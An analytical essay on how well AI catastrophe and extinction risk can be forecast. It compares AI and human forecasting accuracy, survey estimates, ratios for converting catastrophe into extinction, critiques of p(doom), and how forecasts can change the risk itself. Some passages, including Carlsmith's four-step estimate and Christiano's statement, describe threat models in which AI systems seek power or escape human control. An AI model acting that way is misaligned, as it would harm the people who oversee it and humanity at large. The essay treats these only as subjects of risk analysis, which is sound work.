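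*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI models, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. In July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

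LEAP panelists had expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. AI came very close to beating that score at least a year and a half before 2028.

FRI urges caution about the result. The superforecasters last forecast for the benchmark in 2024, so FRI has to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions, and its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The systems' margins of error also overlap with the superforecasters'. FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026.

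Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although experiments have shown that they do better in teams. This criticism is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome.

Metaculus has a fresher comparison, because its Pro Forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems each season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of Pros beat a team of the best AI forecasters by 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026 the gap was only 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville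 (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

Together, these results are convincing evidence that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. Many of these systems are specialised, though, and Alexander estimates that general models such as those in AIRO are about six months behind.

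### Why the record may not carry over to catastrophes

A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the ranking depends on events a few weeks or months away. AIRO's longest forecasts cover 74 years. As with the XPT's participants, accuracy on short-term questions may be little evidence of skill at such long-term ones.

A model could match the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still overstate every rare danger by a factor of ten, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors this small in absolute terms. If the right probability is 0.5% and a model's forecast is 5%, the error worsens its score on that question by an average of only 0.002 points. If one question in ten were of this kind, the model's overall score would worsen by 0.0002 points, about a hundredth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

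A few researchers have tried longer-range questions, but they can only compare the answers with each other. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. The agreement suggests that the systems are competent, but all three could have made the same mistake.

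Forecasts on questions about AI may be particularly weak. Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, most recently with the Millennium Problems. If AIRO's models still underestimate it, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe may be too low, even if they judge everything else correctly.

### Whether the models repeat human estimates

AI models might also do well by repeating what people have already predicted. On ForecastBench's market questions, most forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, so the model added almost nothing of its own.

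Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether other entries did better than simply copying the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that was demonstrably better. The scores on the benchmark's index, where higher is better, show how much the price helped:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
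| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| FRI's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| FRI's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |

Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. This overstates the problem for AIRO, because its models can search for news and the baseline models could not. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to have added some information beyond the price, although the evidence is not strong.

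AIRO's questions have no comparable market price, but a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe will soon find human estimates. The models' forecasts are close to those the XPT's experts made in 2022. The XPT's AI experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, and AIRO's figures are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the XPT's experts gave a 20% chance and AIRO's figure is 19%.

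This could be a coincidence. People have published many estimates of these risks, and any new set of numbers would probably resemble one of them. The models could also have found LEAP's much lower forecasts, which were more recent. Still, the match is close enough to investigate. FRI could start by counting how often the models list human surveys among their main sources. It could also run the models with and without access to other people's forecasts, as it already does with market prices on ForecastBench.

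Even a model without web access may have been trained on text about the XPT, and the four models probably shared much of their training text. Their agreement with the XPT's experts, or with one another, should therefore count for less than agreement between people who made their estimates separately. Averaging AIRO's 12.3% with the XPT experts' 12% as if they were independent might count the same opinion twice.

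## What can be inferred from the estimates

The main projects asked different people about different events, so their headline figures are not estimates of the same thing. The figures below are medians, except the one for the bet, which is the chance of doom at which both men break even if money earns 3% a year after inflation.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Incentive | How it resolves | Headline figure |
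|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 Metaculus users | No humans left, any cause | 2100 | Site scores after the deadline | "No" if anyone is known to be alive | 1% |
| 413 Metaculus users | Population falls by at least 10% in five years, any cause | 2100 | Site scores after the deadline | Population estimates | 35% |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | AI outside human control ends the world | 1 January 2030 | $100 paid in advance | Yudkowsky owes $200 if the world goes on | 27% |
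| XPT superforecasters and experts | Population below 5,000, any cause | 2100 | Rewards for predicting others, none for one's own forecast | Comparison with other people's forecasts | 1% and 6% |
| XPT superforecasters and AI experts | Population below 5,000, caused by AI | 2100 | The same | The same | 0.38% and 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None for accuracy | Never | 5% |
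| 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | None tied to the outcome | Nobody could confirm such a collapse by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| LEAP experts | AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | No outcome to score before the event or the deadline | Death counts | 5% |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | AI-caused event kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | None | Death counts | 12.3% |

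Among the questions with a 2100 deadline, only jzima's on Metaculus requires every human to be dead. The XPT question could resolve yes with almost 5,000 people still alive, and the LEAP and AIRO questions could do so with more than seven billion. The highest estimate, 35%, is for an event that could leave about 90% of humanity alive.

### Converting a catastrophe forecast

To get from LEAP's 5% to a probability of extinction, we need to know how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction:

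P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

According to Hadshar's figures for the XPT, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 18% of the median for catastrophe caused by AI among superforecasters (0.38/2.13) and 25% among AI experts (3/12). Applying these ratios to LEAP's 5% gives an extinction risk of 0.9% to 1.25%. This range looks plausible because it lies between the XPT's two medians for extinction caused by AI and is close to the 0.7% that Metaculus' chain of population forecasts implies for all causes.

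But other ratios give very different results:

| Source of the ratio | Extinction ÷ catastrophe | LEAP's 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All XPT superforecasters | 18% | 0.9% |
| All XPT AI experts | 25% | 1.25% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16 people) | 4.8% | 0.24% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5 people) | 8% | 0.4% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier survey | 100% | 5% |

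In the survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, the figure was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing human extinction by then. Taken literally, this implies that an AI that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone, which few respondents can have believed.

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe may not give any forecaster's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 10%, and the chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction at 50%, 2% and 5%, in the same order. Their extinction forecasts are then 1%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The median is 0.5% for extinction and 5% for catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 10%, but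 none of the three forecasters gave that estimate.

A sounder method is to calculate the ratio for each respondent and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP's ninth wave to find AI's share of all catastrophic risk. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes 67% of the risk to AI. Dividing the median AI risk (10%) by the median total risk (15%) gives the same answer here, but the two methods can give different answers.

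Even a ratio calculated this way would describe the XPT's participants in 2022, not LEAP's in 2026. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, and its members have seen four more years of AI progress. Some of them expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the catastrophes that still happen will tend to be sudden ones, which may be more likely to kill everyone. The ratio also depends on the deadline, and among XPT superforecasters it was 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100.

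LEAP's result sets an upper limit on the panel's estimates of extinction. Extinction would count as a catastrophe, so each consistent panelist's probability of extinction can be no higher than their probability of catastrophe. The median expert's estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 should therefore be at most 5%, but a more precise figure would require asking the panel about extinction directly.

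### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would not base policy on even a well-measured estimate of 5%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify estimates of extinction from AI well enough for that purpose.

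Insurers can justify an estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accident rate among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable class for AI. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents tell us little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt is more hopeful and, in *Forecasting AI (Overview)*, describes using past catastrophes and extinctions as a reference class to get a starting estimate. That is reasonable, but the final estimate will then depend mostly on how forecasters adjust it for AI.

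Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No similar model exists for AI risk, which depends on future technology and how governments respond.

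The estimates therefore rest on judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of estimates from the XPT's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Among superforecasters, the 75th percentile was 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because giving a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety.

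Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, which might otherwise show whether to trust them, could not reveal a tendency to exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never answers below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, an organiser would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better.

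These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck hide the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. Suppose the organiser also chose only events with true probabilities spread evenly between zero and 1%. The better forecaster's average advantage would be 0.000033 Brier points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance would be roughly

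(1.645 × 0.00058 / 0.000033)² ≈ 800

An organiser could plausibly find 800 independent questions about small risks, such as bank failures or outbreaks of rare diseases. In principle, the results would show whether forecasters exaggerate such risks. But someone who judges bank failures well might still misjudge AI, so the lack of comparable cases is a much stronger objection than the difficulty of scoring.

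### Why decisions still need probabilities

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of extinction at a cost as bad as losing a million lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, it is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above

1,000,000 / (0.5 × 8,200,000,000) = 0.024%

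A government that rejects the measure purely on cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It could also reject the measure because it doubts that it would halve the risk, which is another judgment about probability.

The size of the risk can matter even when the benefit of reducing it looks obvious. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the case for a new institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. He notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is right if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. If it instead falls by 0.1% of its present value, and that value is 1%, the expected saving is 82,000 lives. Gowers is too uncertain about the risk to argue for any particular figure, but he still supports the institute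 because the stakes are so high.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist, because they don't require an estimate of the risk. It doesn't help governments decide on a measure whose drawbacks are justified only if the risk is high. A reader of their essay also asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that principle is about freedom and provides no evidence that the risk is low.

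*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a report on MIT's Delphi study in the Australian trade publication IDM, explains that many official frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory precautions. An expert's estimate can therefore have legal or practical force, so officials need to check what the experts meant by "catastrophe".

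Another reply is that people can inspect and correct a structured estimate. Hadshar lists one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four steps:

- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that could seek power (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive (40%).
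- Some systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).

The product of the probabilities is 13.5%. Someone who gives the third step only 10% gets 3.4%, and both people can see that they disagree about that step. Carlsmith's inputs are still judgments, so the calculation does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But it lets critics find mistakes, as they did when FRI misreported LEAP's forecast of rapid AI progress, which FRI then corrected.

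### Missing records of extinction

Nobody can belong to a species that has already died out, so human history would contain no extinctions however high the risk had been. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show why this can lead people to underestimate such risks. Suppose a certain disaster had a probability P of happening in the past, and humans would have survived it, or evolved after it, with probability Q. Among the possible histories with people to study them, the share that contains the disaster is

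PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the probability of a disaster (P) is 50% and the probability that humanity survives it (Q) is 10%, the probability that survivors find the disaster in their historical record is 9%. Someone who read the risk directly from that record would therefore underestimate it more than fivefold. If Q is zero, the disaster never appears in the record. The same formula applies to a forecasting score that only survivors can collect.

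Researchers can reduce this selection effect by using evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon. The effect matters less for superintelligent AI because that danger is new, so humanity's long survival would be almost no evidence about the risk even without it.

Some philosophers and physicists have instead tried to use humanity's position in history to estimate the risk. The doomsday argument starts from the idea that a person should not expect to be among the first 1% of humans who will ever live. Simpson's version, in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), gives humanity an even chance of ending before the total number of births doubles. Simpson puts the resulting risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, which compounds to about 14% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

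The calculation uses no information about weapons, diseases or AI, and it depends on treating oneself as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. *How to Select Observers* (2020) rejects that assumption. It concludes that considering how observers are selected should not change one's probability of living in a short-lived world, except by ruling out worlds that have already ended. Even if Simpson were right, facts about AI could justify a much higher or lower estimate, so the 14% does not show whether the XPT's superforecasters or experts were closer to the truth.

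### How a forecast can change the risk

A forecast of catastrophe may lead people to prevent it. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction without new precautions and 2% with them, and governments will take the precautions only if the published forecast is at least 5%. Any forecast of 5% or more would then reduce the risk to 2%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 10%, so no published figure could be right.

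Forecasters can avoid this by giving two numbers, one with the precautions and one without. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that this would work for AI. For an asteroid, "without precautions" means that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. The line between ordinary development and safety work is blurred, but a question can still define a baseline, as MIT's study did by asking experts to assume that organisations and governments took no new measures.

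Warnings might also make people less careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. For example, an added extinction risk of 1% a year lowers the expected value of a benefit 30 years away by about 26%. The model does not measure how people respond to published forecasts. Gowers had earlier avoided reading about the risk for a different reason, a fear of discovering a moral duty to act.

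### Personal statements of p(doom)

The best-known numbers are personal estimates rather than results from forecasting projects. AI researchers often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI causes a disaster. Some people mean extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Published figures go as high as 99.99%, the estimate given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

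In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). He gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched AIRO a year later, it described this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but Amodei had given no deadline and had not mentioned extinction. The gap between his estimate and those of LEAP's experts may therefore be smaller than FRI's comparison suggests.

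In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The event and deadline are clear enough to compare the estimate with other forecasts. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, more than 25 times the yearly risk implied by the 3% chance of extinction by 2100 given by the XPT's AI experts.

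The conditions on Hubinger's 10% estimate are less clear. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that it applies "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger meant that, and thought there was an even chance of effective safeguards, the overall probability could be little more than 5%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then changes the deadline by describing the statement as a forecast for 2030.

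Speakers and listeners may also understand the same number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance that a plane will crash. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a range of 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone making such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

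A forecast in words can convey more than a percentage alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in September 2026 that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gave no probability of extinction, but his statement makes clear which condition matters and that losing control would not necessarily kill everyone.

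In an elicited forecast, unlike a personal statement, an organiser fixes the event and the deadline, puts the same question to many people and records who answered. Readers of the XPT can check its definitions, the participants' reasons and the disagreement between groups. They can do little of this with one sentence from an interview. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and extends the criticism to the XPT. The XPT's figures are indeed subjective, and combining them does not guarantee accuracy.

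In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what these estimates are for and observes that people also make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not improve a decision. Harford gives the example of a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what kind of computers would supply it. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of extinction from AI would still need to know how it might happen and what would prevent it.

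Harford is more positive about forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the causes are the same. LEAP's panelists most often expected smaller AI disasters to result from cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A count of such errors could show whether companies are using AI carelessly, but would be weak evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people.

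### Ranking risks, tracking change and locating disagreement

The forecasts can be useful for comparing risks even if the percentages are wrong. Someone who overstates every small risk tenfold still ranks those risks correctly. College graduates' estimates fell by factors of several hundred thousand when FRI changed the answer format, but AI's share of the total barely changed. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how large the risk from AI was, but both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100.

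A ranking can still be wrong if the errors differ between risks. Estimates for asteroids are based on physics, while those for AI are based mostly on judgment, and people may overestimate risks that are in the news. A ranking also does not settle how to spend money. Hadshar notes that if nothing can be done about the risk from AI, its size makes no difference to the decision.

Repeated forecasts can also show changes in opinion, even if they are biased, as long as the bias stays constant. If a panel always estimates twice the true risk, a rise from 2% to 4% still means that its members think the risk has doubled. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question about AI's overall impact that it had first asked LEAP in the summer of 2025, and expectations had risen. For such comparisons, the wording and the people should stay the same. When FRI replaces one of AIRO's models,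 it could run the old and new models together for a while to see how much the replacement changes the forecast.

Disagreement among forecasters is useful if the questions reveal its source. Narayanan and Kapoor see the wide range of estimates as a reason to ignore them, but the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants used that range to find out what people were disputing. Much of the dispute was about timing. Neither the collaboration nor the accuracy of short-term forecasts has shown which side was right.

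FRI could also find out where LEAP panelists disagree by asking each of them how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. Two panelists who both give extinction a 1% chance might still disagree sharply. One might put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the chance that it would kill everyone at 50%, while the other might put them at 20% and 5%.
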